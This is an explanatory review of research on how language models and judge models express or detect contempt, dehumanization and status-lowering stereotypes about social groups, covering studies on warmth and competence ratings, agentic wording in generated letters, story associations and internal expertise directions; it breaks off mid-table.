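Newer judges' verdicts can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on texts chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

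Arguing with the judges had a much larger effect. When they judged whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, expressions of mild doubt changed 19% of verdicts on average, and 69% changed when another model argued against the verdict over several turns. Across the study, the changes were usually away from the correct answer.

The smaller figures apply here, because a researcher scoring outputs has no reason to argue with the judge. They still matter if contempt is rare, because random changes in the verdicts could affect as many texts as contain contempt. The researchers found that disagreement among several judges was the best inexpensive sign of an unstable verdict. A study could send the texts on which judges disagree to human raters.

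### Detecting dehumanizing language

Some models struggle to tell dehumanization from other kinds of hate, though its crudest forms, such as calling people rats or insects, should be easier to spot. In *Beyond Hate Speech* (2024, revised 2025), Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues tested four models, all now old, on 906 dehumanizing posts and 906 others. When about half of the other posts were harmless, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 85% correctly. When all the other posts were hateful in some different way, such as insults or threats, Claude's best result fell to 78%. Qwen2.5 7B reached 68%, Mistral 7B 58%, and GPT-4.1-mini 50%, no better than chance.

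Claude's 78% also depended on the prompt. Without examples, it scored only 54%. The better prompt gave five examples and asked the model to label each post as blatantly dehumanizing, subtly dehumanizing or neither. The researchers got 78% by counting only the "blatant" labels. When they counted the "subtle" ones too, accuracy dropped to 54%, because Claude had labelled most of the hateful posts as at least subtly dehumanizing. Some of those labels may have been reasonable, since an insult can also be subtly dehumanizing. But a judge model that can't separate insults from subtle dehumanization is of limited use for polite text, where any dehumanization is likely to be subtle.

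The researchers also tried simpler signals, including negative words, verbs that suggest a lack of agency, and words associated with vermin. None was more than about 55% accurate.

Errors differed by target group. Mistral was especially likely to call other kinds of hate dehumanizing when the targets were gay men, Chinese people or trans people, and it more often missed dehumanization of refugees and South Asians. Claude made fewer false alarms but missed more cases about lesbians and immigrants than about other groups. The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the researchers divided each group's errors by all posts about that group. If few of a group's posts are dehumanizing, a judge could wrongly flag a larger share of them, so the group's false-alarm rate can be higher even if the judge treats every group alike.

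*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) tested a different task, in which the model OLMo 2 32B rated replies to hateful posts. Its ratings of the replies' aggressiveness had a correlation of .42 with human ratings when the hate was aimed at women, but only .10 when it was aimed at Muslims. No group had consistently better or worse agreement across all the qualities tested, so a researcher can't assume that a judge that works for one group and one question will work for another.

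### Condescension and microaggressions

Datasets of condescension are closer to what a polite chatbot might write. TalkDown (2019) draws on Reddit comments, and Don't Patronize Me! (2020) on news stories about vulnerable communities. The better detector in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) had an F1 score of 0.528. F1 combines the share of condescending texts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, so a detector at 50% on both would score 0.5. This result from one team's system doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do. Xiang and colleagues note that human judges also find condescension hard to detect.

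Condescension is hard to detect partly because recognising it can depend on context. In *CPCLDETECTOR*, a study of Chinese video platforms, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors had missed some condescending videos because the existing dataset left out viewers' comments. They added 103,000 comments to a new version.

*Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors* (2025) defines microaggressions as everyday slights that convey a negative attitude towards members of marginalized groups. Realistic examples are hard to collect. *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025) started with 1,000 workplace emails that contained no microaggressions, so it had to use generated examples, which two raters checked without knowing how they had been made. A detector may do well on generated examples by learning patterns specific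 to the generated text and still miss slights in ordinary emails.

Researchers usually define condescension datasets by reference to vulnerable groups, and microaggressions by reference to marginalized ones, so these datasets can't show whether a detector would flag the same sentence about men, Christians or city people. To find out, a researcher would have to put different group names into the same sentences and have people rate all the versions.

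### Turning a concept into checkable patterns

A judge model asked only whether a text is contemptuous has to supply its own definition. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, recommend first writing the definition as a set of patterns. Each pattern is a sentence with slots, plus a list of what may fill each slot and definitions of the important terms. One of their patterns for hateful rhetoric covers text that mentions a target group and expresses hate towards it. The hateful expression may be a slur, a negative stereotype or dehumanization, defined as comparing a group to animals, disease or existential threats. A judge can check for these much more easily than for hatefulness in general.

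A pattern for the country Dana might be "The text presents [person] as needing help with [task], the task is part of their role, and nothing in the prompt suggests they need help." The judge would then answer three specific questions, and if two researchers disagreed about the result, they could see which question caused the disagreement.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a related approach in which a judge answers ten separate questions about a comment, including some on respect, status and dehumanization. The researchers also ask which kinds of group the comment is about, and political ideology is one of the options.

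Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to draft the patterns, either directly or through a longer process with a literature review and a simulated panel of experts. Two expert co-authors rated the results from 1 to 5. For hateful rhetoric, both sets of AI-drafted patterns scored 1 for clarity, 2 for how easily they could be turned into a measurement and 3 for level of detail. A set the researchers derived by hand from a published paper scored 1 on all three.

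The experts found one flaw that matters for comparing groups. The definition of a target group included some characteristics that were missing from the list of permitted answers, so a judge working from the list couldn't record hate aimed at groups with those characteristics. The patterns can also be too narrow. The definition of dehumanization above would miss a text that treats people as if they had no feelings but doesn't compare them to anything. The patterns give others a written definition to criticize and correct, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether using them makes a judge's labels more accurate.

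### How judge errors create false differences

Even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are contemptuous, and the judge flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of the rest (its specificity). The table applies these invented figures to 10,000 outputs about country people. The outputs about city people are contemptuous just as often, but the judge's specificity for them is 92%.

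| | Country people | City people |
|---|---|---|
| Contemptuous outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Other outputs | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 490 | 784 |
| Total flagged | 650 (6.5%) | 944 (9.4%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 17% |

Only about a quarter of the flags for country people are right, because harmless outputs far outnumber contemptuous ones and the judge flags some of them by mistake. The model also appears to show more contempt for city people, by about 3 percentage points, although it treats both groups the same. Generating more outputs would only make this false gap look more certain.

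A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For country people, this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. For city people, it gives (0.0944 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.92 − 1), which is also 2%. But if the researcher used the specificity for country people for both groups, the estimate for city people would be 5.9%, almost three times the true rate.

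Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each group, which takes a lot of human labelling. With 200 harmless texts per group, the margin of error on the difference in specificity would be about 5 percentage points, too wide to detect a 3-point gap. With 1,000 per group, it would be about 2 points. A quicker first check is to change only the group's name in each text and run the judge again. If the judge flags "The board is helping her with the budget" more often when the text says Dana is from the city than when it names another group, the difference comes from the judge.

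## Do models describe some groups as less warm or less competent?

The most direct way to find out is to ask a model what the people in a group are like. Researchers have done this for more than a hundred groups, and the answers rank some groups below others. But when a model calls a group incompetent, it may be giving its own description or reporting what other people think, and the wording of the question often allows either reading.

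### Lists and ratings

Researchers ask models about this in two main ways. In free listing, they name a group and the model lists words to describe it. In a rating task, the model scores each group on traits the researchers have chosen.

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) used free listing to study 87 groups in American society, including Catholics, atheists, Republicans, nurses, gamers and rednecks. They represented these groups with 1,366 terms, such as "millionaire" for rich people. For each term, they told three models to list 50 characteristics that "most Americans would think describe" such people, then sorted the answers with dictionaries of stereotype words.

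In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models rate residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions from 1 to 5 on eight traits. Four traits measured warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring), and four measured competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition).

Ratings don't show which traits come to mind first. Nicolas and Caliskan cite surveys in which Americans rated nurses and doctors about equally high on both dimensions, but mostly mentioned warmth when they described nurses in their own words and competence when they described doctors. A model could do the same with country and city people. Suppose it gives both groups 4 out of 5 for competence, but 20 of its 50 words for city people concern ability and only 5 of its words for country people do. If all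 25 words are favourable, their average direction is also the same for both groups, and the difference appears only in the number of ability words.

A word list doesn't show how strongly a trait applies, so if "capable" appears in the lists for two groups, a reader can't tell which group the model rates as more capable. A request for 50 words also asks for far more than the one to ten that people volunteer in most surveys. In GPT-3.5's lists, 7.8% of first words concerned sociability, compared with 17.5% of fiftieth words, while words about ability tended to come early. A user who asks for a quick description is therefore likely to get a different mix of traits than the full list contains.

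### What models list

Nicolas and Caliskan sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. Four are parts of warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The others are status, beliefs, appearance, emotion, health, occupation, deviance (how unusual a group seems), geography, membership of other social groups, and a leftover category that includes family and culture. When the researchers grouped the answers by similarity of meaning, without the dictionaries, they found much the same topics.

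These dimensions covered 93.5% of the answers from GPT-3.5, 94.3% from Llama 3 and 88.4% from Mixtral. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3. Similarly, in the surveys by Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) that first produced the scheme, about 14 dimensions accounted for 80% to 95% of what people wrote.

A test limited to warmth and competence would therefore miss more than a third of what the models listed, including some content that could matter for status. GPT-3.5's answers about heterosexual people often included words like "normal" and "average", whereas its answers about gay people more often named social groups. Neither kind of word describes warmth or competence, but calling heterosexual people "normal" implies that they are the standard.

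The two chat models also used more pleasant words than people did, whose answers were close to neutral on most topics. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average pleasantness of the words was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.26 for Mixtral. For Llama 3, which the researchers used as a base model, it was −0.03, too close to zero to count as negative. The gap between the chat models and the base model may mean that chat training makes descriptions more positive, but the three models came from three developers, so other differences could also explain it.

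Models can describe groups positively on average and still describe one group less favourably than another. The models described poor people more negatively than rich people on most dimensions. GPT-3.5 described women and men about equally favourably, but it wrote more about sociability when describing women and more about assertiveness when describing men.

Refusals can also leave a study without results for the groups that developers worry about most. GPT-3.5 answered every question about Black people with only warnings, so the researchers had to exclude Black people from its results. Ostrow and Lopez had a similar problem with Gemini 1.5, which refused about a third of their prompts about gender and sexuality until they turned off its safety settings.

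All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Di and colleagues tested models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and still found large differences between groups. Changing only the region moved a model's rating by at least one point on every trait, and by up to three points on a scale that spans four points.

### Warm or competent, but often not both

The regional ratings look much like the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues found in people. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average scores for four regions, chosen to show each combination of warmth and competence.

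| Region | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Tibet (Xizang) | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Shandong | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Shanxi | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Average of all 34 regions | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Across the 34 regions, warmth and competence were negatively correlated in all six models, from −0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 in GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 correlation is weak enough to be due to chance, but the other five are not. The three Chinese and three American models ranked the regions similarly to one another, with an average correlation of 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. Each model's rankings were also similar in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.75.

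Across the 31 mainland regions, competence ratings correlated with gross domestic product (.81 on average) and income per person (.68 on average), while warmth ratings had weak negative correlations with both. The stereotype content model predicts this pattern if the language models, or the people who wrote their training text, infer ability from status. But gross domestic product also reflects a region's size, so part of its stronger correlation with competence may come from how often people write about large regions.

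Some ratings for individual traits are harsher than the averages. GLM-5.2 gave people from Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, 4.95 for diligence but only 2.9 for capability and 2.9 for intelligence, so its competence score for them combines a high rating for hard work with low ratings for ability. People from Henan had the lowest or joint-lowest trustworthiness score in at least five of the six models, although the same models rated them 4 or higher for diligence.

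Di and colleagues did not survey Chinese people, so their figures can't show whether the models exaggerate or soften the public's stereotypes. Ostrow and Lopez did compare models with people for their seven groups. People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence.

### Low on both dimensions

In the stereotype content model, contempt applies only to groups seen as low in both warmth and competence, and few groups in these studies clearly are. "Low" also means low compared with other groups. The models Ostrow and Lopez tested gave every group an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings can be read as contemptuous only by how the groups rank.

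Nonbinary people are the clearest case in that study, since both the human participants and most of the models placed them towards the bottom on warmth and competence. Ostrow and Lopez conclude the same about bisexual people, but the evidence is less consistent because the human participants placed them in the middle, with gay men and lesbians. Gay men and lesbians scored lower than heterosexual people mainly on competence.

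When Ostrow and Lopez asked for keywords instead of ratings, people's most common words for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5 gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". But Gemini, like the human participants, had "confused" among its top words for bisexual people.

The keywords also show how hard it is to score competence. The dictionary counts "brave" and "resilient" as signs of competence, but writers often use them about people who have suffered. A model that calls lesbians resilient and men competent is scored as praising the competence of both, though only "competent" suggests that someone would be good at a job.

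Poor people are a likely candidate for low ratings on both warmth and competence. In Nicolas and Caliskan's results, the models described them less favourably than rich people on most dimensions, but the comparison is only with the rich. In the regional study, the inland provinces of Shanxi and Jiangxi fell below the average on both warmth and competence in at least five of the six models. Some of the gaps are tiny. Qwen3.7-Plus rated Shanxi's competence at 3.625 against an average of 3.632, a difference too small to be evidence by itself. The consistency across models is stronger evidence, although the models may share much of their training text and so are not independent sources.

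### Asking without naming the group

A chat model asked directly about a group can refuse or give a carefully worded answer, so some researchers avoid asking about the group. *From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), published in *American Psychologist*, looked for stereotypes of Jewish people in fictional biographies.

GPT-4 Turbo produced 252 American names, half of them Jewish (such as Noah Weiss) and half not (such as Tyler Johnson). It then wrote a biography of about 100 words for each, including a home, a job, and good and bad traits. The researchers removed the names and any mention of religion, and had language models and 378 people rate the characters. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, raters judged the characters who had started with Jewish names to be more intelligent, confident, assertive and efficient, but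 less friendly, warm and likable. They also considered them more privileged, dominant and obsessive. The researchers found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) quotes two of the biographies. In one, Zachary Oppenheimer is a sharp-minded, ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. In the other, Curtis Stewart brings history to life, is stubborn and cynical, and is very supportive of others. The two men are the same age, so the requests differ mainly in the name.

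This profile belongs in the envy row of the stereotype content model, not the contempt row, because it combines high competence with low warmth. Most of the words are compliments on their own, but together they resemble the old antisemitic picture of Jews as clever, cold and controlling. The researchers also asked models which fictional characters fitted the profiles. For the Jewish profile, the models named Walter White from *Breaking Bad* and Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. For the other profile, The JC reports, they named Ron Weasley, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson.

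The result can equally be read as a downgrading of people with names like Tyler Johnson, who came out as likable but less intelligent, less efficient and less assertive. This is the more direct downgrading of ability. Readers may also associate Tyler and Kyle with a different social class from Gabriel Horowitz, as well as a different religion, and a biography that makes someone a financial analyst raises his apparent competence through the status of his job. Comparing the Jewish names with other names typical of well-educated families would show how much of the effect is specific to Jewish people.

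Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, used a different indirect test. They gave a model two labels, such as Ethan and Kwame, and ten words, five favourable and five unfavourable, such as "proficient" and "inept". They told the model to write one of the labels after each word. They ran separate versions for competence, sociability and morality, and compared ten pairs of groups defined by race, gender or health.

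The researchers labelled one group in each pair as advantaged. The score is the share of the advantaged group's words that are favourable, plus the share of the other group's words that are unfavourable, minus 1. If Ethan gets four favourable words and one unfavourable one, and Kwame gets one favourable word and four unfavourable ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group is favoured overall.

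Seven of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, associated sociability more with the advantaged groups, with averages between 0.25 and 0.42. The eighth, DeepSeek-V3, gave only 17 usable answers. Averages for morality ranged from −0.01 to 0.18. Averages for competence ranged from −0.25 to 0.10, so on average the models hardly favoured the advantaged groups, and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the other groups.

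A model can average near zero even when it treats the groups very differently in individual responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's competence scores averaged −0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.93. A spread that wide requires most scores to lie near the two ends. Claude usually gave nearly all the favourable words to one label, but sometimes that was the advantaged label and sometimes the other, so the scores cancelled out. The task encourages this because two obvious sets of words and two labels look like a matching exercise.

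The choice of groups also makes the averages harder to interpret. Li and colleagues counted women as the advantaged group in comparisons with men. A model that describes women as more sociable and men as more competent would therefore raise the sociability average and lower the competence average. The "unfavourable" sociability words also include "quiet", "independent" and "contemplative", which are not really insults. Results for each pair of groups would be much more useful here than the averages.

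A second test prompted models to think of a group, describe an everyday object, and then label the description a comedy or a tragedy. Claude chose comedy 77.7% of the time for advantaged groups and 78.0% for the others. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest gap, choosing comedy 53.2% of the time for advantaged groups and 45.2% for the others. Most models showed almost no difference, so this test adds little evidence of downgrading.

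### Reporting a stereotype or endorsing it

If someone asks a model what most Americans think of welfare recipients, the answer "lazy" may be correct, judging by the surveys. A sociology textbook would include the same information, and no one would accuse it of contempt. Reporting a stereotype means stating that people hold it, while endorsing it means treating it as true, for instance by using it to describe or judge someone. As the table shows, several of the studies above asked models to report stereotypes.

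| Study | What the researchers asked for | What a low score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas and Caliskan | Traits that most Americans would name | Knowledge of a stereotype |
| Ostrow and Lopez, survey questions | Society's view, with the model's "personal beliefs" excluded | Knowledge of a stereotype |
| Ostrow and Lopez, stories | A description of, or story about, a member of the group | Use of a stereotype in writing |
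| Di and colleagues, ratings | "Your default impression" of a region's residents | Possibly the model's own judgement |
| Gutman and Gilead | A biography to suit a name, then ratings without the name | Use of a stereotype in writing |
| Li and colleagues | A label for each word | An association between words |

The researchers asked about society's views because surveys of people usually use the same wording, which makes comparison with human data easier, and because a cautious chat model then has less reason to refuse. With this wording, however, a model could give nonbinary people a low competence score on Ostrow and Lopez's survey questions without ever relying on the stereotype itself.

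The objection explains less than it seems to. If the models were simply reporting public opinion, their answers should have been about as negative as the public's, but the chat models gave kinder answers than people did to the same kind of question. Their answers were therefore not accurate reports of public opinion, nor were they clearly the models' own opinions. They look more like a politer version of a known stereotype.

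Di and colleagues' wording comes closer to asking for the model's own judgement, because it doesn't mention the public. But the prompt assumes that the model has an impression of people from Shanxi, requires a number and forbids any explanation, so the model can't answer that it has no basis for judging them. Because the model can draw only on what people have written, its "default impression" may also be a report of the public's views.

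One check is to ask the same model for most people's view of a group and for its own, then compare the answers. Nicolas and Caliskan mention preliminary analyses in which some features of the stereotypes stayed the same under both wordings, and they suggest that models may not distinguish much between the two. Even a perfect match would be ambiguous, since the model might share the public's view or might be repeating it both times. A clear difference would be more informative, because a model that answered "most people consider them unintelligent, but I have no reason to" would be reporting the stereotype without endorsing it.

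Writing tasks offer better evidence because nobody asks the model for a stereotype. Ostrow and Lopez had their three models write descriptions and stories about members of each group. The groups' relative association with competence words roughly matched the survey. In the stories, women healed others and campaigned for justice, while a man learned to rock climb and grew stronger and more confident. Nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters struggled a great deal. In one story, villagers condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals."

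The villagers hold that character in contempt, but a story about prejudice can still be entirely on the victim's side. The repetition is troubling because a character who is always a victim is seldom in charge of anything. The prompts also matter, since a model told to imagine "a bisexual" may take this as a request for a typical one. Gutman and Gilead's prompt has the same weakness. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, GPT-4 Turbo had to imagine itself as a novelist who was good at matching names to character traits, which comes close to inviting a stereotype.

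Di and colleagues also had their six models choose between two people who differed only in region, in nine situations. They compared every pair of regions in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first candidate couldn't produce the result. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and situation, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's lost every one. A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison. But in a question such as which of two equally qualified students to send abroad, the preference is the model's own, so it is harder to argue that the model is only reporting other people's views.

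Some of the nine situations are weaker evidence than others. Three asked which of two people was more likely to hold a certain job, such as cleaner or lawyer, and a model could reasonably answer that from regional employment figures. The question of whom to trust with an important matter is stronger evidence, because the prompt states that the candidates have the same record and ability. If a model still prefers the person from Shanghai, it is counting region in that person's favor.

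A model's answers about a stereotype may not show whether it relies on that stereotype in other writing. One model might readily explain that many Americans think country people are simple, then write a story in which Dana, who is from the country, analyzes the budget line by line. Another might refuse to generalize about country people but still write a story in which the board helps Dana with the figures.

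## Do models give some people lower-status roles and less agency?

When a model writes a reference letter or a short story, it has to fill in what the person in it does, even though most users who request these texts aren't asking what a group is like. Across thousands of texts, those details can lower a group's standing. The model might give some people less prestigious jobs, or give two people the same job but write that one ran the project and the other supported the team.

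### Counting who acts and who helps

To measure the second kind of difference, researchers sort sentences into agentic ones, about leading and achieving, and communal ones, about caring and helping. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, trained a small language model to sort them. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in an agentic and a communal style, and two people checked the labels. The model classified 91.7% of test sentences correctly. Counting words from agentic and communal lists classified 46.7% correctly, the same score as calling every test sentence communal.

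The classifier's score comes from sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to be clearly one or the other. Real letters also contain sentences that are neither, such as "I have known Dana for six years", but the classifier still labels them as one or the other.

The measure for a text is the ratio gap:

ratio gap = % of sentences that are agentic − % of sentences that are communal

Suppose a model writes this letter:

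> Dana redesigned the library's budget in her first year. She persuaded the council to restore its grant. She set up the finance committee. She always makes time for new members. Her colleagues enjoy working with her.

Three of the five sentences are agentic and two are communal, so the ratio gap is 60 − 40 = 20. If the model had written that Dana "helped to set up" the committee, and the classifier counted that as communal, the gap would be 40 − 60 = −20. One sentence can change a short letter's gap by 40 points, so researchers need averages over many letters. Because the two percentages add up to 100, a 10-point difference between two groups' average gaps means one more agentic sentence in every twenty.

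### Letters, biographies and reviews

Wan and Chang tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are now old models. Their 5,400 prompts asked for biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors. Each prompt gave a name, race, gender, and job or department, but no achievements, so the models had to invent those.

Texts about men were more agentic than texts about women in all nine combinations of model and text type, by 6.6 to 11.5 points. This was also true within each of the four racial groups. The differences are modest, roughly one sentence in 17 to 30, but they are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Texts about Black people had a lower ratio gap than texts about White people in all nine combinations, and texts about Asian people had a higher one than texts about White people in three.

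The table shows the average ratio gaps in Llama 3's reference letters.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.8 | 16.6 |
| Asian | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| Hispanic | 21.1 | 7.7 |
| Black | 13.0 | 5.5 |

The scores for White men and Black women were 20 points apart, or about one more agentic sentence in every ten. Black women had the lowest score in five of the nine combinations. Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four, including all three text types for Mistral, so the paper's title describes some models better than others.

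A ratio gap is informative only when compared between groups who receive the same kind of text, because zero isn't a neutral point. All three models' reviews of professors had negative gaps for every group, perhaps because reviews often mention helping students.

### Who the characters turn out to be

Newer models also give characters different roles and backgrounds depending on their group. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories were in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. They didn't measure agentic wording, so their results can't show whether these models repeat the differences found in the older models' letters.

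Each prompt specified one of 79 facts about the main character, such as a religion or a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a family dinner or a blood test, for a total of 2,844 prompts per language. The models generated the rest of each story, but the prompts included instructions to reveal the character's background and suggested details such as education, religion and politics. Ordinary stories probably contain fewer such details, and the instructions may have encouraged stereotypes.

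Three smaller models then recorded each character's profile, and the researchers kept the answers that most of them gave. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, about 5% of the recorded details contradicted their own reading. They measured associations by lift:

lift = share of a group's characters with a trait ÷ share of all compared characters with that trait

If 10% of female characters do administrative work, compared with 4% of characters of all genders, the lift is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The researchers kept statistically reliable associations with a lift of at least 2. A trait with a high lift can still be uncommon, since 90% of female characters in this example do something else.

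The strength of an association can also depend on which trait the prompt specifies. When the prompt gave a character a job in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8. Nine models chose such a job unusually often for characters the prompt described as Jewish, with a lift of 2.4. Even with the higher lift, Jewish characters may be a small share of those given these jobs if the models seldom make anyone Jewish unprompted.

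Pooling the languages gave 784 associations. The researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it was common in reality. Each association got about eight ratings, and the researchers called it harmful if its median harm rating was at least 4. By this standard, 118 associations (15%) were harmful. Every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger and more capable models did no better.

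The table gives some of the harmful associations, using counts and lifts that Le Jeune and colleagues published with the paper.

| Fact in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating | Common in reality, according to raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | No college education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Manual job | No college education | 23 | 4.7 | 3.8 | Yes |
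| Non-binary | Arts or creative job | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Christian | No college education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Jewish | Business, finance or law job | 9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | No |
| Farming job | Illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Woman | Administrative or support job | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | Yes |

Much of the downgrading in these stories concerns social class, and some of it affects majority groups. Fourteen models disproportionately gave heterosexual characters no college education. In a separate analysis, male characters were also unusually likely to lack a college education in all ten languages. Checking only for women in support jobs would have missed these patterns.

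An association can be rated harmful without being low in status, such as the one between non-binary characters and creative jobs. Ratings from about eight people are also unreliable for any single association. For example, the panel gave an average of 4.3 to the association between city dwellers and childlessness, but only 1.6 to the one between children and homelessness.

About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries.

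Christians attracted more harmful associations in the seven languages where the researchers treated them as the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English the word "Christian" often led models to write about working-class Latin American immigrants. If so, the association between being Christian and having no college education may come from a stereotype about class or immigration rather than religion. The analysis compares only two attributes at a time, so it can't separate these explanations.

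### Do models recognize the harm?

The same 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings had a correlation of .62 with the human ones. Models gave harm ratings 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people did for associations involving education, income, employment, religion, politics, and urban or rural life, among others, and slightly higher ratings for gender. These differences are small, and the panel was about 90% White and entirely British, so disagreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the pattern was similar across developers, and education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations. A judge model may therefore be least sensitive to the kind of downgrading that models produce most.

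Le Jeune and colleagues report that models and people agreed 77% of the time on the simpler question of whether an association was harmful or benign. This is lower than the 85% agreement with the panel that would have resulted from calling all 784 associations benign.

Telling models to be fair has had mixed results. Wan and Chang added a request to show no bias in agency across gender or race. Differences between groups shrank overall in Llama 3, grew in Mistral and barely changed in GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors, the difference went from 5.6 points in favour of men to 16.8 points in favour of women. Le Jeune and colleagues found that forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

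### Tracing competence inside a model

A model may also represent people as more or less competent without showing it in the text. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers averaged the long lists of numbers that each model uses internally to represent text, first for sentences that suggest expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and then for sentences that suggest a beginner. Subtracting the second average from the first gave them a direction, **e**. They then scored how far the numbers for a new text, **h**, pointed that way:

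expertise score = (**h** · **e**) ÷ length of **e**

If each vector had two numbers instead of thousands and **e** were (3, 4), the length of **e** would be 5. A text represented as (2, 1) would then score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.

The researchers applied this method to 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations. When the user claimed a job relevant to the question, the score rose in nearly every occupation, so it seems to track claimed expertise. It also changed when the user mentioned only race, gender or income, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores to White men. Differences by gender and income also varied between occupations, so averaging across occupations can hide them.

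Next, the researchers altered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of **e** as they answered. Adding it made the answers more complex and subtracting it made them simpler, as measured by formulas based on word length, sentence length and unfamiliar vocabulary. In the unaltered models, race and gender had little effect on complexity, but all three models gave simpler answers to low-income users than to high-income ones. Mentioning a relevant job generally narrowed that difference.

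The same alteration changed hiring decisions on 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma 2 2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. The rate rose to 74.6% when the researchers added the direction and fell to 24.8% when they subtracted it. Subtracting it also lowered Llama 3's rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. For Gemma 2 9B, adding the direction made no difference, but subtracting it lowered the rate from 78.4% to 52.7%.

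These results show that the direction can affect who gets hired, but not that it normally causes discrimination. The unaltered models' hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal scores differed between groups in the hiring task, but in an appendix they report no significant differences. It is also unclear whether the direction represents expertise specifically. Llama 3's expertise scores were often higher for candidates it rejected, and altering similar directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed hiring rates.

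### Compared with what?

Whether a difference counts as downgrading depends partly on the baseline. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) use both equal treatment of groups and real-world statistics as baselines. They asked four models, now old, to invent profiles of people, including their social class and occupation. The prompts either stated the person's group or signalled it with a name.

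The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini portrayed people as lower-class when given only a name, with 50 profiles per group. The US figures are approximations calculated from the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report.

| Group signalled by name | Lower-class in GPT-4o-mini's profiles | US figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
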